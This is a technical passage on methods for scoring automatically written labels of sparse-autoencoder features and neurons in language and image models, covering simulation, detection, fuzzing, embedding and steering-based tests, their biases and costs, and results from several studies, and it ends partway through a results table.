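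A label can score low because the feature has no short description or because the simulator is bad at applying a good one. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that larger simulators do better but that even the best one in the 2023 study fell short of human performance. The notes also describe an experiment in which Bills and colleagues changed the unit to fit the label. They started from a random direction in one layer, wrote a label for it, adjusted the direction to match the simulated activations, and repeated both steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons in that layer. High scores are therefore possible when the unit matches its label, but the experiment doesn't show how many units in an ordinary model have a good label.

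### Random-only and top-and-random test sets

A random-only test draws all its fragments at random from the corpus. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the better test if there is enough text, because it shows how the feature behaves in ordinary use. But a feature that fires on one token in a thousand has a 53% chance of not firing in 640 random tokens. The true activations are then all zero, and the correlation is undefined.

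The usual compromise is a top-and-random test, which draws half the fragments from the strongest activations and half at random. Atkinson and Feucht also justify this test by noting that many neurons are polysemantic, so no simple label can fit their whole range. Testing mostly at the top, they argue, shows how well the method might work on units with a single meaning. This is a reason to distrust the score when a label is supposed to describe a real feature.

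Random-only scores are much lower than top-and-random scores, both for Bills and colleagues' neurons and for Cunningham and colleagues' SAE features. Some of the drop comes from small samples, because a few strong activations account for much of the true correlation and a small random sample will usually miss them. SAE features still scored higher than random directions and the other baselines with random-only scoring, most clearly in the early layers. Because absolute scores depend so much on the test set, a simulation score means little unless its test set is also reported.

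Even the random half of the test may contain no texts where the feature is inactive throughout. Cunningham and colleagues required the activation to vary within each random fragment, so an SAE feature, which is zero on most tokens, fires somewhere in every fragment of the test.

### Why simulation favours broad labels

Suppose the "don't stop" feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the simulator applies the broad label "the word 'stop'" by predicting 1 for every "stop" and 0 for every other token. If a test of 100 tokens contains two "stop" tokens, both after "don't", the predictions match the activations exactly and the correlation is 1.

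Now replace eight of the other tokens with "stop" in phrases such as "bus stop", where the feature is silent. The simulator predicts ten activations, and only two occur:

mean of a = 0.02, mean of s = 0.10

covariance = 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.018

standard deviation of a = √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14

standard deviation of s = √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30

r = 0.018 / (0.14 × 0.30) = 0.43

Eight tokens have lowered the score from 1 to 0.43, although the label and the feature haven't changed. A top-and-random test almost never includes any of these tokens. Five random fragments from the ten-million-token corpus used earlier have about a 3% chance of containing one.

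When the feature and the concept are both rare and the feature is simply on or off, the formula reduces to

r ≈ √(specificity × sensitivity)

so a simulation score over a whole corpus would penalise both kinds of error. Without silent "stop" tokens in the test, every label has a sensitivity of 1 and only specificity counts:

| Label | Score without silent "stop" tokens | Score over the whole corpus |
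|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" (too broad) | √(1.00 × 1.00) = 1.00 | √(1.00 × 0.10) = 0.32 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" (too narrow) | √(0.60 × 1.00) = 0.77 | √(0.60 × 1.00) = 0.77 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad label ties with the correct one in the first column and comes last in the second. Someone who chose between the broad and narrow labels by simulation score would pick the worse one. EleutherAI calls this a bias toward recall, meaning the label's recall, which is the feature's specificity.

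### How activation strength enters the score

Simulation is the only one of these methods that tests predictions of activation strength, but strong activations dominate the score. The invented feature has 700 weak activations (mean 0.5), 250 middling ones (mean 2) and 50 strong ones (mean 6). The correlation depends on squared values. If we assume for simplicity that every activation equals its group's mean, the sums of squares are 175, 1,000 and 1,800, so the weak group has 70% of the activations but only 6% of the total of the squares. A simulator that predicts the middling and strong activations exactly and predicts 0 for all the weak ones would still score 0.97. A high simulation score is therefore almost no evidence that the label fits weak activations, even when the test covers the whole range.

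Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier instead. They say that most of an SAE feature's variance could come from whether it fires at all, so a predictor that outputs the average non-zero activation when the feature is on and zero otherwise might capture most of it. For a rare feature, this predictor captures more than half the variance only if the standard deviation of the non-zero activations is smaller than their mean. For the invented feature, it captures 44%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.67.

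They also argue, independently of this, that because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all texts, a label is of little use if it can't tell those texts from the rest, however well it tracks activation strength. Simulation as researchers usually run it hardly tests whether a label can tell them apart.

### Ablation scores and trained simulators

Bills and colleagues also used a stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. The tester replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's predictions of the next token change:

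ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's mean activation)

A score of 1 means that the replacement made no difference, and 0 means that the simulated activations did no better than a constant. This score gives more weight to errors that matter to the model, but it takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues mostly used the plain correlation instead, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Neither this score nor the correlation tests the effect claim.

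*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that when the same model is both explainer and simulator, the explainer could misunderstand a concept, or even write in a private code, and still get a high score if the simulator has the same misunderstanding. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people, who preferred the labels with higher scores. A cheaper precaution is to use models from different companies as explainer and scorer, as Delisle and Tan did with Qwen and Mistral.

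A tester can also train a dedicated simulator. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both an explainer and a simulator on neuron activations. They used simulation scores to rank candidate labels and trained an 8-billion-parameter explainer on the best ones. A trained simulator can be small enough to run on every feature. But an explainer trained on one simulator's scores should have a different scorer for its final test, because its labels may only suit that simulator. A trained simulator may also learn which tokens tend to activate features in general and make little use of the label. Chen confirmed this risk with a small model.

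### Detection

Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt tells the scorer that it is a linguistics researcher, gives it the label and five unmarked texts in random order, and asks which of them the label fits, as a list of ones and zeros. A few solved examples come first. The score is usually the balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of silent texts rejected)

Plain accuracy can mislead when the two groups of texts differ in size. EleutherAI's 2024 version of the test used 50 activating texts, five from each decile, and 20 non-activating ones. A scorer that accepted every text would have an accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. If the scorer's probabilities are available, the tester can calculate an AUROC from them instead, which avoids forcing a yes or no on borderline texts.

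The published prompt has flaws that anyone reusing it should fix. It tells the scorer to answer 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled", although a detection test has no marked tokens. In one solved example, the label is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The sample answer accepts a text about a tight end and another about a tackle and a guard, but rejects one about a defensive end. A strict reading of the label would accept only the first text and a loose reading would accept all three, so the example gives no consistent rule for how literally to take a label.

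Detection is easier for a model than simulation. Smaller models can do it reliably, according to EleutherAI, and the scorer writes only one digit per text. The tester can therefore use more texts from more of the activation range. Every text also counts equally, so an error on a weak activation lowers the score as much as an error on a strong one.

Detection is weak because the scorer doesn't have to find the active token. For example, the label "the word 'don't' or 'can't' before 'stop'" is wrong if the feature fires on "stop", but it would get a perfect detection score because it matches exactly the right texts. This error is harmless to someone who wants to find texts about not stopping, but it would mislead someone tracing how the model computes its next token, because they would look for the feature one position too early.

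With only random negatives, detection passes broad labels just as simulation does, so it needs the hard negatives described earlier.

### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, each text has some tokens between markers. Paulo and colleagues prompt the scorer to accept a text only if every marked token fits the label. The score is again balanced accuracy.

This rule can be too strict for labels of features that fire on several tokens in a row, because the scorer can't record partial agreement. In the idiom "over the moon", the active tokens include "the", which doesn't fit a label such as "words for things in the sky". Rejecting that label is right, but the rule could also reject a label like "figurative nouns", which at least fits "moon".

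The negatives come in two forms that test different things. EleutherAI's 2024 version used only activating texts. It drew seven from each decile, marked the active tokens in five, and marked random inactive tokens in the other two. The text fits the label either way, so the scorer has to use the marks. EleutherAI reported that fuzzing "utterly fails" on the wrongly marked texts and suspected that the task was too hard for the model. The scorer may also have answered based on whether the text matched the label, without checking the marks.

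The fuzzing tests that Chen examined on Neuronpedia instead take their negatives from texts on which the feature is silent, and mark tokens in those. This makes the task easier, because both the text and the marked tokens are usually wrong. But a scorer that ignores the marks can now do well by judging the text alone, so a high score no longer shows that the label identifies the right tokens. (Chen also found that the number and position of the marks can give the answer away.)

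Neither form catches the broad "stop" label. The scorer correctly accepts "stop" when it is marked in the activating texts and correctly rejects random marked words such as "of" and "table" in the negatives, so the broad label gets a perfect score. The tester can only catch the error by marking "stop" in a text such as "the bus stop", where the token fits the label but the feature doesn't activate. A good fuzzing set would therefore include activating texts with the wrong tokens marked, to test location, and hard negatives with the token that best fits the label marked, to test breadth.

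### When the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE feature of Gemma 2 9B with a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The feature mostly fires on the word "is", in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento…". Its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. When "is" appears between markers, as in fuzzing, the scorer classifies it as such a verb. Without markers, as in detection, the scorer rejects texts on which the feature fires and accepts others on which it doesn't, including one containing "is better in the long run".

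A high fuzzing score with a low detection score usually means that the label names the right kind of token but not the context in which the feature fires on it. This is most likely with common tokens, since a label about linking verbs fits almost any paragraph. But the detection score may also be low because the scorer misses a small word when it isn't marked. To distinguish these cases for the linking-verb label, the tester can mark "is" in texts where the feature doesn't fire. If the scorer says the label fits, the label is too broad and needs the missing context. If the scorer rejects these texts, it can apply the label correctly when the token is marked, and the detection score understates the label's quality.

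The opposite pattern, a high detection score with a low fuzzing score, suggests a label that describes the subject of the texts but names the wrong tokens, like the label about "don't" and "can't" above.

Simulation can disagree with fuzzing even though both concern tokens. Another feature, labelled "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", has a fuzzing score of 0.97 but a simulation score of 0.19. The fuzzing scorer only has to see that the marked tokens belong to a link, whereas the simulation scorer has to work out which parts of the link activate the feature, and these aren't specified in the label. Which score is the better summary depends on the use, because the label is good enough for recognising what the feature responds to but not for predicting its activation token by token.

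### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues also tested two scores that don't require the scorer to answer questions. The surprisal score uses a base model, one trained only to predict text. If a label z describes a text x well, the text should be more probable after the label than after an uninformative one, z₀:

information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

The baseline label z₀ was the phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A text that is 20 times as probable after the real label as after z₀ has an information value of log 20, or about 3. Comparing the two probabilities mostly corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. The score is the AUROC when this value is used to separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Every token in a text contributes to its probability, so the score probably works better for labels about a subject than for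 labels about one small word.

The embedding score is simpler still. A 400-million-parameter embedding model measures how similar the label is to each text, and the score is the AUROC of that similarity. A 7-billion-parameter model did not do significantly better. This method works for labels about subject matter but fails for many about grammar or particular words. For example, one feature fires on "plus", as in "plus installation and construction costs", and its label describes conjunctions and additional information. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" and the label scored 0.73, but the embedding score was only 0.43 because a sentence about construction costs doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions.

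Another label, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, had an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. The texts tended to mention motion, but the simulator predicted activations on the wrong words. In one passage it predicted an activation on "waited" but not on "to close down", where the feature fired.

### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues counted the tokens needed to score one label on 100 texts. Part of the prompt is the same every time, so a provider can store it and charge less for it.

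| Method | Input tokens | Of which reusable | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 |

All-at-once simulation reads the predictions for a whole text from the model's probabilities in a single pass. It needs probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which the providers of leading closed models don't offer, so simulators that use those models have to write out their predictions token by token. At 2024 prices, scoring 100,000 labels with Llama 3.1 70B would have cost $588 by detection, $3,600 by all-at-once simulation and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation. These prices are out of date, but the ratios between token counts are still useful.

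EleutherAI's earlier figures cover only five texts per feature and are much lower, at $125 per million features for detection or fuzzing with GPT-4o mini and $4,700 for simulation. Scaled to 100 texts, its token counts are about 16,000 for detection or fuzzing and 480,000 for simulation, close to those in the table.

The ratios also depend on how the tester works. Without counting the reusable part of the prompt, all-at-once simulation would need about three times as many input tokens as fuzzing instead of five. Simulation studies also seldom use 100 texts. At the same rate per text, a ten-fragment test like Cunningham and colleagues' would need about 10,500 input tokens, fewer than detection needs for 100 texts. Detection and fuzzing can test ten times as many texts with roughly twice the input tokens, and 100 texts are enough to cover every decile and include a good number of silent texts.

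Embedding is the cheapest method, at about 4,000 input tokens per label on a much smaller model, or $50 for 100,000 labels.

### How far the scores agree with each other and with people

Paulo and colleagues calculated all five scores for 800 labels of SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, using 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't for each label. They also asked people to rate 81 labels against about 700 texts, with at least five texts per label. The four grades ranged from a label that is "not related to the text" to one that describes which tokens activate the feature. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and ignore the size of the differences.

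| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 0.34 |

The scores fall into two groups. Fuzzing and simulation test a label on particular tokens and agree well with each other, while embedding and surprisal test it on whole texts and agree even better. Detection also uses whole texts but correlates strongly with fuzzing too. Simulation correlates least with the other scores, with an average of 0.41 across its four correlations, although Paulo and colleagues say this of surprisal, which averages 0.47 in their own figures. Because scores in the same group tend to agree, high agreement between two of them is weak confirmation of a label. Detection and fuzzing are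 a better pair because each compensates for a weakness of the other, although they still overlap a good deal.

Fuzzing agrees best with human judgments, but 81 labels are too few to show that it is better than detection. Their 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection. There is stronger evidence that both agree with human judgments better than the two cheapest methods do.

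A score can also agree with human raters without being accurate. The highest grade is for labels that describe the activation of the tokens, which favours scores that concern tokens. Like the raters discussed earlier, these raters judged only how well a label fitted a given text, so a score could match their ratings perfectly and still fail to detect labels that are too broad.

The results also depend on the scorer, so scores from different scorers aren't comparable even when the method and texts are the same. With the same labels, the median detection score was 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.70 for the 8B version, and the fuzzing scores were 0.76 and 0.70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than the larger Llama on either task, but it did better at simulation, with a median of 0.33 against 0.29. Its simulation scores also agreed more closely with the other methods, so part of the disagreement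 in the table may come from a weak simulator. Chen found similar differences on OpenAI's neurons, where the same labels averaged 0.160 with GPT-4, 0.125 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers.

On a sample of 100 features, human-written labels had a higher median simulation score (0.36) than labels written by Claude (0.30) or Llama (0.29), but all three scored within a point or two of each other on detection and fuzzing. The human labels may have been more exact about which tokens activate the feature, which matters more when the scorer has to predict the activation on every token.

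### Choosing a score

For most labels, the best choice is to run detection and fuzzing on the same texts, including hard negatives and examples from the whole activation range. The embedding score is useful for a first pass over a large SAE, as long as labels that score low are tested again rather than rejected. Simulation is worth the extra compute when someone needs to know how strongly a feature fires on each token. It is sensible to repeat any of these tests on a fresh sample, since van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that detection was the most stable of the scores they compared, simulation was very sensitive to the random draw, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout.

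| Score | What it tests | What it can miss | Cost per label, 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the label predicts the strength of the activation at each token | Labels that are too broad, when few silent texts contain the concept; poor fit at weak activations | 105,000 input tokens all at once; 497,000 input and 47,000 output tokens if token by token |
| Detection | Whether the label picks out the texts on which the feature fires | Labels that name the wrong token in the right texts; labels that are too broad, without hard negatives | 17,000 input tokens |
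| Fuzzing | Whether the label fits the tokens on which the feature fires | Labels that leave out the necessary context, unless silent texts have fitting tokens marked | 20,000 input tokens |
| Surprisal | Whether the label makes activating texts easier to predict | Patterns that involve only one or two common tokens | Two readings of each text by a base model |
| Embedding | Whether the label resembles activating texts more than silent ones | Patterns of grammar, spelling or single words | 4,000 input tokens on a small model |

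## Testing whether steering the feature produces the labelled effect

All the scores described so far measure how well a label predicts when a feature fires. A label can score well on all of them without describing how the feature affects the model's output. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Later layers might use it to start the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

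A feature's effect can also be easier to label than the contexts in which it fires. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but the preceding texts have no simple description, and the feature's detection score is only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An explainer given only these texts has to infer what the model was about to write, which means approximating much of the model's computation up to layer 32. The task is easier if the explainer is given the words that become more likely when someone increases the feature's activation, because it then only has to identify that they concern reputation.

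### Running a steering test

A tester can change a feature in three ways. If x is the model's activation vector at a token, dᵢ the feature's decoder direction and fᵢ(x) its current strength, they are:

| Intervention | New activation vector | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify | x + α·dᵢ | Does more of the feature bring the concept into the output? |
| Clamp | x + (c − fᵢ(x))·dᵢ | Does the concept appear when the feature has the same strength c on every token? |
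| Ablate | x − fᵢ(x)·dᵢ | Does the concept disappear without the feature? |

All three edit x itself. Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction would add reconstruction error, which could change the output even if the tester edited no features. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this by encoding x, raising one feature, decoding the result and adding the error back. Because the decoder is linear, this is equivalent to the formulas above.

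Ablation is informative only on texts where the feature is active, since removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing. Amplification works on any text, but it can push the feature far above any value it reaches naturally, and the model's response to such values may be irrelevant to its normal behaviour.

A full test then runs as follows:

1. Collect about 30 prompts that played no part in writing the label and don't mention the concept.
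2. Choose the intervention and the tokens to apply it to, usually the last token of the prompt and everything the model writes after it.
3. Set the strength by how much the output changes, since the same coefficient α can have very different effects for two features.
4. Generate text from every prompt with and without the intervention, using the same sampling settings.
5. Repeat this with random directions and with other features, at the same strength.
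6. Mix up the outputs, hide where each came from, and have a person or a model match them to labels. The options should include the true label and labels of other features.
7. Rate the fluency of each output separately.

With three labels to choose from, a judge who guesses will match about 10 of 30 outputs correctly, and 15 or more about 4% of the time. A pass mark of 15 is therefore reasonable for one label, but about 43 of 1,000 worthless labels would pass.

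The judge's wrong options matter as much as hard negatives do in detection. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), the researchers steered a feature they expected to make the model write "pigeon", but the model wrote "American Robin". It gave the same answer at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10, with correct facts about robins. A judge choosing between "pigeon", "tax law" and "cooking" would pick "pigeon" every time, so the wrong label would pass. Adding "American robin" or "birds" to the options would expose the error.

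### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues reduce the comparison to one number, the average gain in the log-probability of the label when a scorer reads steered text instead of clean text:

S = mean over prompts x of [ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ]

- x is a prompt.
- g is the text that the model writes after x without any intervention.
- i is the text that it writes after x with the intervention.
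- z is the label.
- p is the probability that the scorer gives to the label after reading the text.

The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It reads a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and p is the probability that it continues with the label. The prompt starts with a few solved examples, such as a passage about the Great Wall of China with the answer "Asia". Paulo and colleagues chose a base model because its probabilities tend to be better calibrated than those of a model trained to chat.

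Suppose the label is "reputation" and there are only three prompts, with these invented probabilities:

| Prompt | Probability of the label after clean text | After steered text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.020 | log 20 = 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.008 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.002 | log 0.5 = −0.69 |

The score is (3.00 + 1.39 − 0.69) / 3 = 1.23. Since e^1.23 ≈ 3.4, steering makes the label about 3.4 times as probable on a typical prompt. A score of 0 would mean that, on average, the scorer assigns the label no higher probability given the steered text than given the clean text.

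This score is meaningless without the strength of the intervention. A strong enough push makes the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and anyone can describe that. Paulo and colleagues therefore measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another:

σ = mean over prompts of Σ p_clean(t) · log [ p_clean(t) / p_steered(t) ]

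The sum runs over every token t that could come next. Suppose that words about reputation have a 2% chance of coming next in the clean model, and that steering raises this to 20% without changing the relative chances within either group of words. The divergence is then

0.02 × log(0.02/0.20) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.80) = 0.15

If a larger coefficient raises the chance to 90%, the divergence is 2.2. The feature and the label are the same in both cases, but the scorer will see far more about reputation in the second set of texts and give the label a much higher score. If one feature is tested at 0.15 and another at 2.2, nobody can tell whether a difference in score comes from the labels or from the force applied. (The wording in the paper could also mean the divergence in the other direction, which gives 0.30 and 3.2. Either will do if the tester uses it for every feature.)

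Even at a fixed steering strength, labels differ in how much they can gain. A label that starts with a probability of 0.05 can gain at most log 20, or about 3.0. A label made of rarer words might rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, a gain of 6.9, and still be very improbable. The score is therefore more reliable for comparing a label's result with its own controls than for ranking labels of different length or wording.

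### What intervention scoring found

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues drew 40 texts of 64 tokens, eight from each fifth of the activation range, and cut each off at the first token on which the feature fired. They used ten of these prompts for the explainer and 30 for scoring. They showed the explainer only the tokens whose probability rose most under the intervention, such as "4", "10" and "40" for a feature that promotes numbers. For scoring, the model generated up to eight new tokens per prompt, once with the intervention and once without. For each feature, they searched for a coefficient that brought the KL divergence to within about 10% of the chosen value.

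The experiment had two controls. The first was an SAE with random directions, the same size as the real one and with 50 features active per token, close to the real average. It tested whether any intervention of the same strength produces output that an explainer can describe. The second shuffled the labels among features in the same layer to test whether steered text makes every label more probable, for instance because odd text makes any claim about an "amplified amount" of something more believable. Real features with their own labels scored higher than both controls, and their advantage over random features grew with the strength of the intervention.

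Scores were higher in later layers, probably because fewer computations separate a late feature from the output. Random features in late layers still had effects that nobody could describe, so closeness to the output isn't enough by itself for a high score.

At layer 32, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores on average. Paulo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that some features with poor activation labels, like the "reputation" feature, are easy to describe by their effects. The correlation was weak in early layers, where all intervention scores are small, and in layer 41, for unclear reasons. We can't use this correlation to decide which kind of label a given feature needs.

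The comparison also uses two labels per feature, one written from activating texts and scored by fuzzing, the other written from the effects of steering and scored by intervention. It therefore doesn't show how often an activation label correctly predicts the effect of steering. To measure this, the tester has to score the activation label itself by steering the feature, as Puri and colleagues do with the faithfulness score in FADE.

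### Swapping a neuron's value between inputs

Huang and colleagues more directly tested the neuron labels that GPT-4 wrote, by copying a neuron's value from one input to another. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001, and any other answer counts against the label.

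Swapping a neuron's value is a stricter test than checking whether steering makes a concept appear. Raising a neuron labelled "years" might make the model mention years more often, but the swap succeeds only if the neuron's value determines which year the model uses.

They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that together cover about 80,000 of the labels, or 27%. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and GPT-2 XL could already solve each task for at least 30 different inputs. They formed 256 pairs of inputs per task and recorded the share of pairs in which the swap gave the expected answer.

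Because a single neuron may do too little to change an answer, they swapped groups, from the top 1% of neurons up to all of them. They ranked the neurons in three ways:

| Ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| At random | The baseline |
| By how confidently GPT-4's labels assigned the concept to the neuron | About the same as random, except for numbers, where it was somewhat better |
| By how closely the neuron's activation followed the concept in the test inputs | Far better than either of the others |

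Someone who wanted to edit how the model handles locations would therefore do about as well choosing neurons at random as searching the labels for "locations". The activation-based ranking has an unfair advantage because it uses the test inputs, but this doesn't explain why the labels do no better than random choice.

The result is weaker evidence against any single label, because a neuron could carry a small part of the information its label describes and still fail this test. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer. Even in the first layer, they had to swap the best 20% of neurons, or 1,280 of 6,400, to get 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swapping a whole layer of neurons had little effect, and they had to swap several consecutive layers at once to get a larger one.

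The ablation score of Bills and colleagues, described earlier, also involves changing the model while it runs, but any label that predicts the activations exactly gets the maximum score, whatever the neuron does to the output. If replacing the full-stop neuron's activations with simulated ones changes the model's predictions by 0.02, and replacing them with their mean changes the predictions by 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. It is 0.8 whether the neuron controls capital letters or counts sentences. For a neuron with almost no effect on the output, both changes are tiny and the ratio is mostly noise.

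### Labels written from the output

If labels written from activating texts often miss the effect, researchers can give the explainer evidence about the effect instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compare the usual method, MaxAct, with two output-based methods. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, then gives the explainer the highest-scoring tokens, all without running the model. TokenChange amplifies the feature on a set of prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most, much as Paulo and colleagues do.

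The two kinds of evidence can also go into one prompt, with an input section showing the feature's activations and an output section listing its associated words. The explainer then writes a label of one or two sentences that covers both. If the two halves are unrelated, the label can state each one. Covering both makes the label longer, but detection can then test the input half and steering can test the output half.

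VocabProj can also label "dead" features, which never fire in the corpus and so have no activating texts to show an explainer. It labelled one of these "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues then used the label to find text that activated the feature.

In their output test, a judge sees a label and three sets of texts, and has to pick the set that came from steering the labelled feature. A judge who guesses will be right a third of the time. The test reverses the matching task in the protocol above by using one label and several outputs, and choosing the alternatives takes the same care. If the other sets come from features on unrelated subjects, even a vague label will be enough to identify the right set.

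A label from VocabProj still needs the steering test because VocabProj skips all the layers between the feature and the output, and those layers can change or cancel what the feature seems to promote. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a way to check for this.

### Which features steer well

Arad and colleagues start from the same projection onto the vocabulary. For each feature, they take the tokens that it seems to promote and ask two questions. The input score measures how well these tokens match the texts on which the feature fires. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature really promotes them. It uses the quantity

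P = (1 − best rank / vocabulary size) × highest probability

where the best rank and the highest probability are those reached by any of the tokens, and the output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a token ranked 500th still has a rank factor of 0.998. In practice, the score is close to the rise in probability of the most likely of these tokens.

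Features with high output scores were much better for steering than those with high input scores, which were fairly ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Steering the feature whose activation label best matches "pigeon" will therefore often work poorly, even if the label is a good description of when the feature fires.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, looked for the same gap between whole SAEs. They trained 90 of them on three language models, scored each by how well a judge could predict its features' activations from their labels, and compared this with how well its features steered. For steering, a judge rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean

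3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero.

If we pick two of these SAEs at random, the one with the better activation labels also steers better about 65% of the time (Kendall's τ = 0.298, leaving ties aside). If we keep only the features that changed the output most, the figure drops to 54% (τ = 0.08), which is indistinguishable from chance. A high detection score for an SAE is therefore little reason to expect good steering from it. These figures compare SAE averages, so they don't measure how often a good activation label goes with a good effect in a single feature.

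To choose features, Wang and colleagues amplified each one and measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed, in either direction. This measure uses no label, yet features chosen by it did better than those chosen by output score:

| Features steered | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
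| Chosen by change in top-token probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, which is the difference between two percentage gains over no selection. The scores in the bottom row are 13% to 41% higher than those above them. They also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which will have raised the result somewhat. All the scores are far below the maximum of 2.

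Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths for each feature on five instructions, then used the best one on five others. This measures how well a feature can steer, so it is the better method for someone who wants to use the feature. Choosing the strength that produces a fixed KL divergence is better for comparing labels, because it measures how clear each feature's effect is for a given amount of change in the model's output. Scores from the two methods can't be compared with each other.

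The tester has to search for a steering coefficient. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the SAE's weights give some indication of which values to try. How closely similar features crowd a feature's direction partly predicts how much steering it needs for a fixed effect. The rank correlation had an absolute value of up to 0.546 in Gemma 2 and 0.266 in Llama 3.1 8B, which is enough to choose a starting value but not to skip the search. The prediction was weaker in deep layers, where steering often needed to be stronger than the experiment allowed. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) applies the same idea to predicting whether a feature's effect is stable across contexts and how far it spreads to other behaviour.

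### Steering visual features

Steering can also supply the evidence for a label in image models. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one SAE feature's direction at every position, asked the language model what the image showed, and used the answer as the feature's label. Adding random vectors of the same length, or another feature's direction, gave much worse labels, so the answers depended on the feature and not just on the prompt.

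They then tested the labels against the features' activations on generated images, much as Kopf and colleagues do. For the encoder of Gemma 3, labels from steering had an average AUROC of 0.675, compared with 0.791 for labels from the five top-activating images with the active regions highlighted. Labels from steering and the top images together averaged 0.838. Steering alone is therefore a poor substitute for top-activating images when describing what a feature responds to, but it adds information that the images lack.

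Steering also helps prevent labels that name something that often appears alongside what the feature responds to. The top images for one feature led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. Birds often sit on branches, so they fill the top images of a feature that responds to branches. Steering starts from a blank image, which has no bird to mislead the explainer. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features where the two methods differed most in locating the active region. For one encoder, 125 features were labelled as an animal from the highlighted top images but as background from steering. The 300 features were chosen as extreme cases, so this isn't an estimate of how common the mistake is.

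Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show the change itself instead of a language model's description of it. They scale a feature up or down in the image patches where it is most active, then use a decoder to turn the altered representation back into a picture. For one feature of a bird dataset, the top images suggested pale tail feathers, tail pose or birds in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail bright white in the reconstructions but did not change the pose.

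To measure whether this helps, they gave a language model evidence about a feature and two new, similar images, and asked which one activated it more. Guessing is right half the time. The results for features of the image encoder DINOv3, with 1,000 features and five pairs each per dataset, were:

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
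| Text label only | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| High-activating images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
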